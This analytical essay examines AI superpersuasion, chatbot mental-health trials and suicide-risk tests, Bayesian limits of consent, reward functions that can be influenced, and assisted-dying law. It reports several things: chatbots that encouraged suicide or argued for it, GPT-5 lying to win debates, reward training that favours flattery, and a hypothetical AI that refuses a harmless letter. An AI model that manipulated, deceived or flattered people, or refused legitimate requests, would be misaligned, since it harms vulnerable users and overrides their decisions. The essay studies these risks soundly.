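In the persuasion experiments, researchers told AI what to argue for. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) instead examined how five models answered ordinary requests for advice from simulated users. All but three of 7,657 replies contained some persuasive technique, but the list of techniques included plain logical argument, so this doesn't mean that the models had hidden aims. In conversations about mental health, the models relied much more on encouragement, which appeared in 53 percent of replies compared with 20 percent overall. An AI that wins policy debates by piling up facts may use quite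 different methods with someone in distress, and these figures don't show whether those methods help.

The first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot tested Therabot, developed by researchers at Dartmouth College. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the 210 participants had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks, with optional use for another four, and 104 to go without it. Symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among users with depression and 31 percent among users with anxiety.

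Those percentages describe how much the users changed, without subtracting any change in the control group. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved anyway. But users improved significantly more than the control group, who were on a waiting list, so time alone does not explain the result.

Because the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, it can't show what about Therabot helped. Users also received daily attention and expected the chatbot to work. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and some may put off seeking other help. C4TBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary of the trial, calls for a comparison with another active treatment. It also reports that staff supervising the chatbot stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate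 responses. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said no generative AI was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. ChatGPT was a more informative control because any clear advantage over it would probably be due to the therapy chatbot's therapeutic design. Depression and anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups, but a trial this small could easily have missed a modest benefit.

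### A trial against group therapy

In a larger trial, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to 12 weeks with a chatbot, 12 weeks of group therapy with human therapists, or a waiting list (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, JAMA Network Open, 2026). Anxiety improved about two points more in the chatbot group than in either of the others, on a scale that runs to 21. Depression improved about two points more in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group, on a scale that runs to 27. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

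The same team gives more detail in a second paper, apparently about largely the same students. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues report the average scores:

| Group | Depression before | Depression after | Anxiety before | Anxiety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI platform | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| Group therapy | 8.2 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
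| Waiting list | 7.9 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 8.7 |

About half of the AI's advantage over the waiting list came from the waiting students getting worse. The AI may have protected its users from a bad period as much as it made them better. Without the waiting list for comparison, the AI's effect would have looked half as large.

The trial compared the AI with one kind of human help, group therapy, but this was not a demanding comparison, because anxiety rose as much in the therapy groups as on the waiting list. ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), which appears to be the trial's registration, describes weekly sessions with 20 students in each group. Anat Shoshani told HCPLive that she would not describe the AI as better than therapy. The trial took place during a long period of stress in Israel, and she suggested that a weekly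 group may not have been enough for some students. The registration also describes a planned comparison with individual counseling, which would be a tougher test.

Very lonely students used the AI about twice as much as those who were not, and loneliness predicted greater improvement, which is relevant to an old person whose friends have died. Three months after the program ended, the AI group still had lower anxiety and depression than the waiting list, though only 64 percent of the students responded at that point. The benefit lasted better than the changes in political opinion, perhaps because students had used the platform for weeks and practiced skills they could keep using.

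Most of these students had mild symptoms, and the registration sensibly excludes anyone with active suicidal thoughts or in a psychiatric crisis. The trial therefore can't show what the AI would do for people who want to die.

### Evidence about suicidal thoughts

The most quoted figure on chatbots and suicide comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), 3 percent of them, about 30 people, reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. Their accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but the survey had no control group, so it can't show how many would have stopped having those thoughts anyway. It also missed anyone who had quit Replika or died.

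In contrast, the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 13 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to have suicidal thoughts, and 14.7 percent said one had encouraged self-harm. Like the 3 percent, these figures rely on memory and have no comparison group, so anyone who takes the 3 percent at face value should do the same with the 13 percent. Respondents may also have understood "encouraged" in different ways. The two surveys covered different people and different chatbots, so we can't subtract one figure from the other.

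Other software has done better in trials. *The Effectiveness of a Smartphone Intervention Targeting Suicidal Ideation in Young Adults* (McGillivray, Hui and colleagues, 2023) describes LifeBuoy, an app that reduced suicidal thoughts in young adults, although many users of such apps lose interest. There seems to be no randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot with suicidal thoughts as its main outcome.

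The most recent study, Glasner, Michero and Stewart's *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (October 2026), describes a safety system added to a chatbot called Sona to find users at risk. A clinician tried to phone users who said on a questionnaire that they had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. In the second phase, the system also looked for warning signs in users' conversations. In the first phase, 13 percent of 624 users reported such thoughts, compared with 20.5 percent of 650 in the second, which admitted only people who already had some symptoms.

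The clinicians usually started calling within about 11 minutes but reached only 31 percent of the people flagged in the first phase and 42 percent in the second. So a plan that relies on the chatbot to hand people over to a human will often leave them with the chatbot. The study had no control group and did not test whether the calls helped.

### When chatbots make things worse

Several families and governments have sued AI companies; Florida, for example, has sued OpenAI. According to 404 Media, lawsuits accuse the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI of making products that assisted or encouraged suicides, among other harms. Courts can examine what a chatbot wrote to a particular person, which surveys can't do. But these are allegations, and even a complete record of the conversations may not show whether the person would have lived if those conversations hadn't happened. Lawsuits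 also can't show how common such cases are, since people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue.

Chatbots can also fail people by disengaging. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients, who disclosed one risk factor after another to the open model OLMo-2-32b. The model nearly always expressed sympathy and told the client to seek support, but it invited them to keep talking in only 14 percent of its replies. By the seventh message, it was only 16 percent as likely to do so as at the first.

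Judd and colleagues worry that users will experience this as rejection. In clinical settings, asking people directly about suicide does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. The study tested one fairly small model, so other systems may behave differently, and it didn't measure the effect on real users. The concern is still serious for people with a long-standing wish to die, since many in the Dutch survey had never told anyone. If a person finally tells a chatbot and it gives them a phone number and asks no further questions, they may conclude that nobody wants to hear about it.

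Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports August 2026 results from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. Most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or suicide-related fiction when they should have noticed the user's distress. Some did so in the same reply in which they urged the user to get help.

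Other tests from 2026 found similar weaknesses:

- Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide. They had more trouble when the risk was subtle or built up over a long conversation, according to the testing company Mpathic.
- In tests by two universities, Grok argued in favor of a simulated patient's suicide, while Claude and GPT-5.2 recognized the warning signs. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* describes the results.
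- Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026) found that all the models in another evaluation handled indirect signs of risk poorly and often gave formulaic replies.

Researchers can use simulated users to test thousands of dangerous conversations without endangering anybody, but they can't learn from them what happens to a person afterward. These tests also judge chatbots mainly by how they treat someone in crisis, for whom a farewell note may be a sign of immediate danger. The 300-year-old woman might want help with a letter to her great-grandchildren after thinking about her death for ten years. An AI that misunderstood her and refused could still pass every one of these tests.

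### From opinions and symptoms to a settled wish

The woman already knows more about her situation than people in the persuasion experiments knew about the issues they discussed. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue beforehand and 7.0 among those who knew less. Policy arguments depend partly on facts that most people have never looked up, and an AI can supply dozens of them. It could also give the woman facts she lacks if her wish rested on a mistake about treatments or about how other people her age have fared. But if she thinks her life is complete, there may be few facts she lacks.

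She also differs from the people in the therapy trials, who were in distress. If low mood is behind her wish to die, the modest benefits in those trials give her some reason to try treatment. But she has no diagnosed depression, and her scores might leave little room for improvement. Even someone whose mood improves may still want to die, as the woman with cancer in Oregon did after her depression lifted. A chatbot might suggest the kind of practical help that Oregon doctors gave, but someone else would have to provide it.

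Companies have released stronger models than the ones in most of these studies, and nobody knows how much more persuasive AI can become. But current results fall far short of the near certainty the case assumes. If the woman rated her wish to die at 90 out of 100 and an AI lowered that by about 13 points, as far as the best systems moved people on policy, her rating would be 77 and she would still want to die.

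## What consent shows if any wish can be engineered away

No AI can yet talk nearly everyone out of a settled wish to die, but suppose one could. After a month of conversation with it, the 300-year-old woman says she wants to live. She means it, and she has no complaint about anything the AI did. We learn very little about her from this, because the AI could have brought nearly anyone to say the same, though many people would take it as proof that the AI was right to try.

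Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A superpersuader can produce a wish to live in almost anyone, whether or not living on fits that person's values.
2. The woman's new wish is therefore almost no evidence that living on fits her values.
3. So her new wish cannot justify the persuasion that produced it.

"Her values" means the ones she had before the AI began talking to her. If we used the values she has afterward, living on would fit the values of nearly everyone the AI had talked to, so the AI could never be wrong.

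### Counting the women who change their minds

Under Bayes' rule, how far evidence should change our confidence in a claim depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women in her position, living on fits the values of exactly 500, but nobody can tell which 500. Before anyone talks to her, the chance that living on fits her values is therefore 50 percent.

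Now a friend argues with each of them. He persuades 60 percent of the women whom living suits and 10 percent of the women whom it doesn't, which makes 300 and 50. Of the 350 women who now want to live, 300 are right about themselves, or about 86 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a change if living suits her ÷ chance of a change if it doesn't)

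With even odds at the start, that is 1 × (0.60 ÷ 0.10), or 6 to 1.

A superpersuader might succeed with 99 percent of the 500 women whom living suits and 97 percent of the 500 whom it doesn't. It would change 980 minds, and 495 of those women, or 50.5 percent, would be right that living suits them. That share is almost the same as the 50 percent we started with. The table also includes an AI that may use only true and balanced reasons, which succeeds with 90 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second.

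| Persuader | Minds changed among the 500 whom living suits | Minds changed among the 500 whom it doesn't | Chance that living suits a woman who changed her mind | Chance that living suits a woman who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 300 | 50 | 86% | 31% |
| Superpersuader | 495 | 485 | 50.5% | 25% |
| AI limited to true and balanced reasons | 450 | 100 | 82% | 11% |

These rates are made up, but they show that consent tells us little when the superpersuader also persuades 97 percent of the women whom living doesn't suit. Its 99 percent rate among the women whom living does suit isn't the problem. Nearly every surgical patient accepts an anesthetic, and their consent still means something because a patient who knows she reacts badly to it will refuse. If an AI persuaded 99 percent of the women whom living suits and only 5 percent of the others, the chance that living suits a woman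 who consented would rise to 95 percent.

The last column matters to people who would honor the wish. If the woman heard a fair and full case for living and still wanted to die, the chance that living suits her would fall to 11 percent. Resisting a superpersuader would also be informative, but only 20 women in 1,000 would do it.

The argument doesn't show that living is wrong for her. If we were already 90 percent confident that living was right for her, on good independent grounds such as projects she keeps returning to, we would still be 90 percent confident after the superpersuader had finished, because her agreement would add no evidence. Someone who thinks a happy life is good for a person whatever she wanted earlier can accept all these numbers and still persuade her, because their reason for doing so never depended on her agreement.

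Consent also gives permission. A patient who agrees to an operation authorizes the surgeon to perform it, even if she has misjudged what is good for her. The woman's agreement doesn't authorize the persuasion in this way, because permission has to come before the act it permits, from someone with a real chance of refusing. Her new wish came after the persuasion, and she had a 2 percent chance of resisting it.

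### Gratitude that the AI produced

At 350 the woman thanks the AI for what it did. If the AI would have left nearly every woman grateful, her thanks are no better as evidence than her new wish was. This matters because people often treat later endorsement, a person's approval of a change already made to her wishes, as the final test of whether interfering was right.

Gratitude after an acute crisis is different, because a friend who sits up all night with someone can't make them thankful a year later. Some people stay resentful, so when someone is glad, their gratitude is some evidence that the help was right. The argument is therefore no reason to withhold emergency help.

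The woman's gratitude would mean more if the AI's influence had worn off first. Present AI systems' effects on political opinions mostly fade within months. If the superpersuader's effect faded in a year and she were still glad 49 years later, her gladness would probably come from how those years had gone. That test would be impossible if the AI stayed with her throughout and kept her contented.

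### A dying man and a patient machine

In Robin Sloan's 2015 short story *The Counselor*, the AI argues for death. Paul Gomez is 95 and has been in a mechanical support bed for 56 days. His end-of-life care agreement requires him to talk for half an hour a day to a health counselor, an AI he helped design 50 years earlier. Medicine can keep his generation alive almost indefinitely at enormous cost, and the government has added a module to the counselor that encourages them to die.

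The counselor never threatens Paul. It asks whether he wouldn't prefer to end his life on a good day like this one. It points out that he reports four bad days for every good one, tells him he is very smart, and brings up the death of his friend Marco. When Paul dismisses this, the counselor plays a recording of Marco and other lost colleagues laughing in a studio when they were young. Paul cries, but by the end of the story he has not agreed to die.

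Marco did agree. Years earlier he had said that nobody should allow such a module, because a counselor should consider only the patient's interests. Then he negotiated with it at length, and it convinced him.

Few readers would think Marco's agreement shows that the counselor was right. If the counselor could have convinced almost anyone in a support bed, then even given his consent, the chance that death suited him is about 50.5 percent. The woman's consent leaves the same chance that living suits her. Anyone who dismisses his agreement but accepts hers needs a reason other than the agreement itself.

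Paul says that Marco had one good day in a hundred at most, which is some evidence that death suited him whatever the counselor said. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since a woman whom an AI has wrongly talked into living can reconsider and Marco can't. But if the AI talks her around again each time her doubts return, she can hardly reconsider either.

In a companion essay to the story, Motherboard raised the concern that a machine's seemingly passive manner may let it apply pressure we would object to from a person. The counselor in the story mostly asks questions and waits, but a doctor who visited every day to ask whether today was the day would soon lose their job.

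### Whose scoring counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out a mathematical version of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step *t*, the system is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, moves to a new state and receives a reward. The goal is to maximize the total reward. Engineers usually assume that one fixed rule assigns the rewards.

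Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ. The total is then

*U* = sum over all steps of *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

and somebody has to decide which θ does the scoring.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first step at −100 by his current values, but once he has changed, he scores each further step at +100. If the AI counts his satisfaction as he feels it at the time, changing him becomes the better choice at the third step, when the total (−100 + 100 + 100) rises above zero. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single plan is best by every set of values the person might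 come to have.

They compare eight rules for choosing whose scoring counts. To apply these to the woman, suppose she now scores each further year of life at −1 and would score it at +1 if the AI persuaded her. Persuading her would take a year, and she could live for 500. If the AI does nothing, her wish stays the same and she dies, which scores 0.

| Rule | Who or what decides | Score if the AI persuades her | What the AI does |
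|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her wishes in each year as it passes | +498 | Persuades her |
| Final reward | Her wishes at the end | +500 | Persuades her |
| Initial reward | Her wishes at the start | −500 | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts | The wishes she would have had without the AI | −500 | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her wishes in each year, but the AI may not alter their course | Not allowed | Leaves her alone |
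| Myopic reward | Her wishes this year, ignoring later years | −1 | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | Whichever wish somebody has declared correct | +500 or −500 | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of wishes she might have must prefer the plan to doing nothing | −500 by her present wishes | Leaves her alone |

An AI given the "final reward" objective tries to bring about whatever the person will later endorse. Carroll and colleagues say this gives the AI "carte blanche" to influence people, because the person's earlier wishes don't count. They also say the objective resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a reply after reading it. A system trained this way can raise its score by flattering the rater or hiding information.

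Five of the eight rules leave the woman alone, but that doesn't show her wish should be honored, since Carroll and colleagues find faults in all eight. An AI that follows a person's initial wishes can keep them from outgrowing those wishes. In one example, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences when he approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. It keeps encouraging those ways of thinking, though he might have come to question them himself. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate a poet's life. An AI that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, and he is miserable. The more cautious rules avoid this kind of harm by letting the AI do very little, so they would also stop it from helping people whose wish to die rests on a distorted view of their lives.

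The mathematics can't determine which wish should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a change that looks sinister or welcome, depending on the story told about them. Bob's numbers could fit the woman or Marco equally well.

### When convincing arguments stop being evidence

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* extends the worry to argument in general. It describes the harm as undercutting defeat, which is learning something that removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, if you learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red, the wall may still be red, but you can no longer tell by looking. Similarly, if the woman learns that her AI is a superpersuader, what it convinced her of may still be true, but she can no longer tell from finding its arguments convincing.

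Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes what this is like. As a young man, the blogger read a book of pseudohistory that seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were nearly as convincing and could not all be true. He concluded that if false arguments sound as good as true ones, one should ignore how convincing they are and keep one's original view.

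The woman could do the same and keep her wish to die however good the AI's case sounded. This would protect her from bad arguments for living, but it would also stop good ones from changing her mind. It also isn't clear that she should trust her original view. If superpersuaders are common, an argument she heard 20 years ago may have started her wish to die. The Slate Star Codex blogger mostly saves this stubbornness for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, but he recommends it to most people nearly all the time. The woman might claim to be an exception because she knows better than anyone whether her days feel empty, but she has no special knowledge of how she would feel at 400.

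### If the AI holds back

A defender of the AI can answer that it doesn't engineer a wish merely by having the power to do so. A boxer who signs a contract with a smaller man hasn't forced him to sign. If the AI could have overwhelmed the woman but only gave her a few true reasons and let her think, we should judge her new wish by how often that method changes people's wishes.

This seems right, but she and everyone else would have to know that the AI held back. Some doubt about that weakens her consent without making it worthless. At the rates in the table, the chance that living suits her after a change of mind is 82 percent if the AI certainly kept to true and balanced reasons. It drops to 77 percent if there is a 10 percent chance that the AI secretly used its full power, and to 62 percent if there is a 50 percent chance that it did.

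A person's wish to die can be her own even if an AI could remove it at any time. She would keep the wish only because the AI allowed her to, but a newspaper that a censor could have banned is still its editor's work. She would have good reason, though, to object to holding the wish so insecurely.

### If persuasion follows the truth

Another answer is that arguments are usually more persuasive when they are right. Researchers can measure how much more, at least for questions with known answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss some of them by text with an advisor assigned to argue for a particular answer.

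In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. On the last question, the advisor always argued against the person's own answer and was right about half the time. GPT-5 persuaded people in 78 percent of cases when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong, compared with 65 and 33 percent for human advisors. If the advisor had a 50 percent chance of being right, an answer adopted after persuasion would have a 66 percent chance of being correct with a human advisor and 55 percent with GPT-5.

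So the AI's success in persuading people was weaker evidence that its answer was right than a human advisor's success was, though this difference could be due to chance. In the first experiment, an AI did slightly better with wrong answers (82 percent) than with right ones (76 percent), but that could also be chance. Participants in that experiment had been only 21 percent confident on average about the question, compared with 90 percent in the fourth. Jones and colleagues suggest that truth helps a persuader mainly when the listener is already sure of the opposite. A woman who has wanted to die for ten years may be that sure of her view.

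The researchers told their AIs to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to say false things. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 made false statements in 96 percent of conversations when defending a wrong answer and in about 5 percent when defending a right one. A ban on false claims would therefore restrict it far more when it was wrong. This somewhat supports the idea that an AI's success would be more informative if it could give only true reasons.

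Giving only true reasons wouldn't be enough, since an AI could still leave out the inconvenient ones, as Anna did with Bob. The online post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that persuasion often works this way. The counselor's remark about Paul's bad days is true. Advisors in the experiments hardly ever misled people using only true statements, but they had no need to, so the results don't show how well an AI could mislead people that way.

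Quiz answers can also be checked. In the third experiment, the AI was either right on every earlier question or wrong on every one, and then defended a wrong answer on the last. When people learned the correct answer after each question, the AI that had always been right persuaded 67 percent of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21 percent. When they didn't learn the answers, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The woman would be like the people who didn't learn the answers. She can find out whether living suits her only by living, and she would judge the result with the wishes the AI had given her.

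The AI's own honesty might not make up for this, because the woman couldn't reliably tell what it really thought from how persuasive or well made its arguments were. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already favor, but that judges tended to rate their arguments for the opposite side as higher in quality.

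A superpersuader could still make a woman's change of mind informative by choosing carefully whom to persuade. Suppose it can tell with 90 percent accuracy whether living suits a woman, and it talks to her only if it thinks so. If she then changes her mind, there is about a 90 percent chance that living suits her. But that confidence comes from the AI's judgment, so her agreement adds almost nothing to what she could have learned by asking the AI for its opinion.

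### If silence is an influence too

Defenders of persuasion can also point out that the AI can't avoid affecting what she wants. If it never mentions her wish, she may take that as approval, and loneliness, friends and what she reads will keep shaping her wishes. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* discusses nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as enrolling people in something by default. Supporters of nudges hoped to guide people toward better choices while leaving them free. An employer has to give new staff some default pension arrangement, so it can't avoid nudging them.

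Silence can even be a technique. The designers in Sloan's story regard pauses as their great contribution, because people can't bear silence and fill it with what is really on their minds. Paul knows this but still complains that pauses take up half of each session.

This is a serious problem for some of the rules in the table. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person's wishes would have developed if the AI had done nothing. For an AI that has talked with the woman every day for 40 years, doing nothing might mean carrying on as usual, avoiding the subject of death, or disappearing from her life. Each would probably leave her with different wishes. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and say designers should be more cautious about influence when it is especially hard to define.

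The engineered-wish argument doesn't need a neutral starting point, though. Its test is whether women given the same treatment end up with different wishes depending on whether living suits them. Both persuasion and leaving them alone can pass or fail this test. A society that pressed every old person to make room would fail, because women would come to want death whether or not death suited them. Good company and honest information would probably pass, because what each woman wanted would then depend much more on her. So even without a neutral starting point, a superpersuader's influence may still be worse than other influences.

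### Asking the person she would become

If neither her old wish nor her new one can be trusted, perhaps the AI should consider what she would want under better conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed something like this as a goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would combine the wishes of all humanity where they agreed, but Yudkowsky began with the case of one person.

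In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. If the woman wants to die only because she thinks nothing can relieve her weariness, but a treatment exists, her volition may be to live.

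Fred's case is easy partly because he would regret opening an empty box. The woman will never regret dying, so the AI can't use later disappointment as evidence. It has to ask what she is trying to get from death and whether she has a fact wrong.

Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong as the questions get harder. Each has a counterpart in the woman's case:

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person now. She might accept at once that a new treatment changes things, but find it incomprehensible that she would want to live after two centuries of philosophy.
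- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. She might want to die whenever she has company and want to live whenever she is alone.
- **Spread** is unpredictability. She might come to want either thing, depending on events that nobody can foresee.

Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," ordinary people should accept his answer, because people are bad at predicting what their friends would want and too fond of running their friends' lives. He thinks different precautions apply to a very powerful AI. It should be slow to act on a distant self's request for something specific, but quick to heed a distant self's warning that the person is about to do something they will regret. This seems to favor stopping the woman from dying. But an AI that stops her every time is also choosing a very specific outcome for her, since it commits her to centuries of life that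 she doesn't want.

She may not want an idealized version of herself to decide for her. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this because it counts only the desires and parts of her personality that she would want it to count. An AI that consulted her wiser self against her will would not be following his method.

A deeper difficulty is that the wiser woman's answer, which the AI has to work out, could depend on the order in which she learns things and whom she learns them from. She might end up wanting to live if she first met people who were happy at 400, but not if she first read the diaries of people who had tired of life at that age. A superpersuader that chose the order and the sources could probably lead her to either answer without telling her anything false, and her agreement would then be no better as evidence than the real woman's. Carroll and colleagues treat Yudkowsky's proposal as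 a case of privileged reward, in which somebody still has to make a moral choice about which values are correct.

The AI could imagine her learning the same facts by a hundred different routes, in different orders and from people who disagree with each other. If she wanted to live at the end of 95 of them, the result wouldn't depend on any one route, and the AI would have a good reason to tell her about it. If the results split evenly, her idealized self would have no clear wish. When results vary that much, Yudkowsky would have an AI leave the matter open or ask a human instead of guessing, and the obvious human to ask here is the woman herself.

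## Rules that would protect the person

Existing rules cover parts of the woman's case. Assisted dying laws set out when a doctor may help someone die, the European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, and AI companies publish rules for their own systems. The people who wrote these rules could assume that persuasion often fails, but several of the protections would stop working against a superpersuader.

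### What assisted dying laws require

The Netherlands, Belgium and Canada require a discussion of other options before anyone helps a patient die. The table shows their rules for a patient who is not close to death. It draws on the Dutch Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Euthanasia Code 2022* (2022), the Belgian Constitutional Court's *Judgment no. 153/2015* (2015), which reproduces the Belgian law, and the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985).

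| | Netherlands | Belgium | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Doctor and patient must conclude together that no reasonable one exists | The same, and the doctor must hold several conversations with the patient | Two practitioners must agree that the patient has seriously considered the available ways to relieve her suffering |
| Shortest wait | None fixed | One month after the written request | 90 days after the first assessment begins |
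| Mental illness as the only condition | Can qualify | Can qualify | Does not qualify |

An adult patient in Belgium has an absolute right to refuse any treatment, according to the legal scholar Genicot. But if she refuses, she may lose the option of euthanasia, because a doctor who thinks the treatment was a reasonable alternative can't agree that she had none. Dutch patients face the same difficulty. Canadian law gives the patient more say, because the test is whether her suffering can be relieved "under conditions that they consider acceptable". She can turn down a treatment and still qualify if she has seriously considered it.

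That difference would matter much more if an AI could direct a treatment that lifted almost any low mood. Nearly every patient with a psychiatric illness would then have a reasonable alternative, so Dutch and Belgian doctors could hardly ever grant such a patient's request to die, even if the law stayed the same. Under the Canadian wording, a patient could still say that she didn't want to feel better in that way.

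Canada, however, excludes people whose only condition is a mental illness. Parliament first set this exclusion to expire in March 2023, then moved the date to 2024 and later to 2027, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026). In October 2026 the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would keep the exclusion indefinitely. His reasons, according to Boston 25 News' *Canada to indefinitely bar assisted dying* (2026), were that doctors don't agree on when a mental illness is beyond treatment and that access to mental health care is inadequate.

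Bill C-41 would remove the expiry date and prevent people who have both a physical and a mental illness from using the mental illness to meet any part of the test. In November, members of Parliament voted 225 to 89 to send the bill to a committee (The Canadian Press, *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases*, 2026). The bill will take effect only if both houses pass it before March 17, 2027. In *Dissenting Report* (2026), their response to the parliamentary committee that recommended the exclusion, Senators Moodie, Wallin and Wells wanted the government to ask the Supreme Court to clarify the law instead.

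None of these laws covers the 300-year-old woman, who has no medical condition. The Dutch government considered a separate law for people who regard their lives as completed, then postponed it. One reason, according to Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen, was that nobody could find criteria for a completed life that doctors could apply reliably. Swiss law does not require a medical condition, but the rules of the organizations that help people die there make it virtually impossible for someone like her to get help.

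### Protection in one direction

Assisted-dying laws test whether a request to die is voluntary. In Canada, for example, the request must not result from external pressure, and an independent witness must watch the patient sign it. No such test applies when the patient withdraws the request, which she may do at any time and in any manner. This makes sense today, because someone who gives in to pressure to live can ask again later. But a superpersuasive AI could cause nearly all withdrawals, and each would look to the doctor like an ordinary change of mind.

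The required conversations would also have far more effect than legislators intended if a superpersuader took part. Belgian law requires several conversations but sets no maximum, and doctor and patient must then agree about the alternatives. The Dutch Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Euthanasia in the Netherlands* calls this a shared decision. A superpersuader would almost always convince the patient that she had an alternative.

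### Whether a changed wish counts as harm

The AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An AI that argues openly and gives true reasons would rarely fall under the ban. Covertly influencing the woman would meet the other conditions, but perhaps not the one on harm.

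Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests in particular. An AI that covertly changed the woman's mind and left her healthy and contented would not obviously have harmed her body or her mind. Her best claim might be financial, if a company had charged her for the extra centuries. The recital also objects to AI that subverts people's autonomy, but the Act treats this as a feature of the technique and requires harm as well, so the covert influence might be legal because it had worked so well.

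*Manipulation and the AI Act* discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which his widow blamed for his death. The harm was obvious, but it would be hard to prove that the chatbot caused it, because he was already in despair. In the woman's case, the superpersuader's success rate would be strong evidence of causation, but a court would struggle to identify the harm.

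Recital 29 also says that the ban should not affect lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, that follow medical standards, for example on explicit consent. That would cover a therapy chatbot whose patient had asked for help with her depression. It would not clearly cover an AI that tried to change the mind of a woman who had no diagnosis and had not asked for help. But the company would need this exception only if the ban applied, and the ban does not apply without significant harm.

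### What companies tell their systems

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave, told them not to encourage or enable self-harm. They also told models not to steer users toward an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term well-being. It rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses people's reason. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong, which is close to Breakey's sunlight test.

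An AI that followed either document could not influence the woman covertly or argue from selectively chosen facts. It would have less clear instructions about what to do instead, because a rule against enabling self-harm may conflict with a rule in favor of respecting her decisions. Companies can also rewrite these documents whenever they like. She might decline to hear an AI's arguments at age 300 and find at 310 that a new version allowed it to raise them again.

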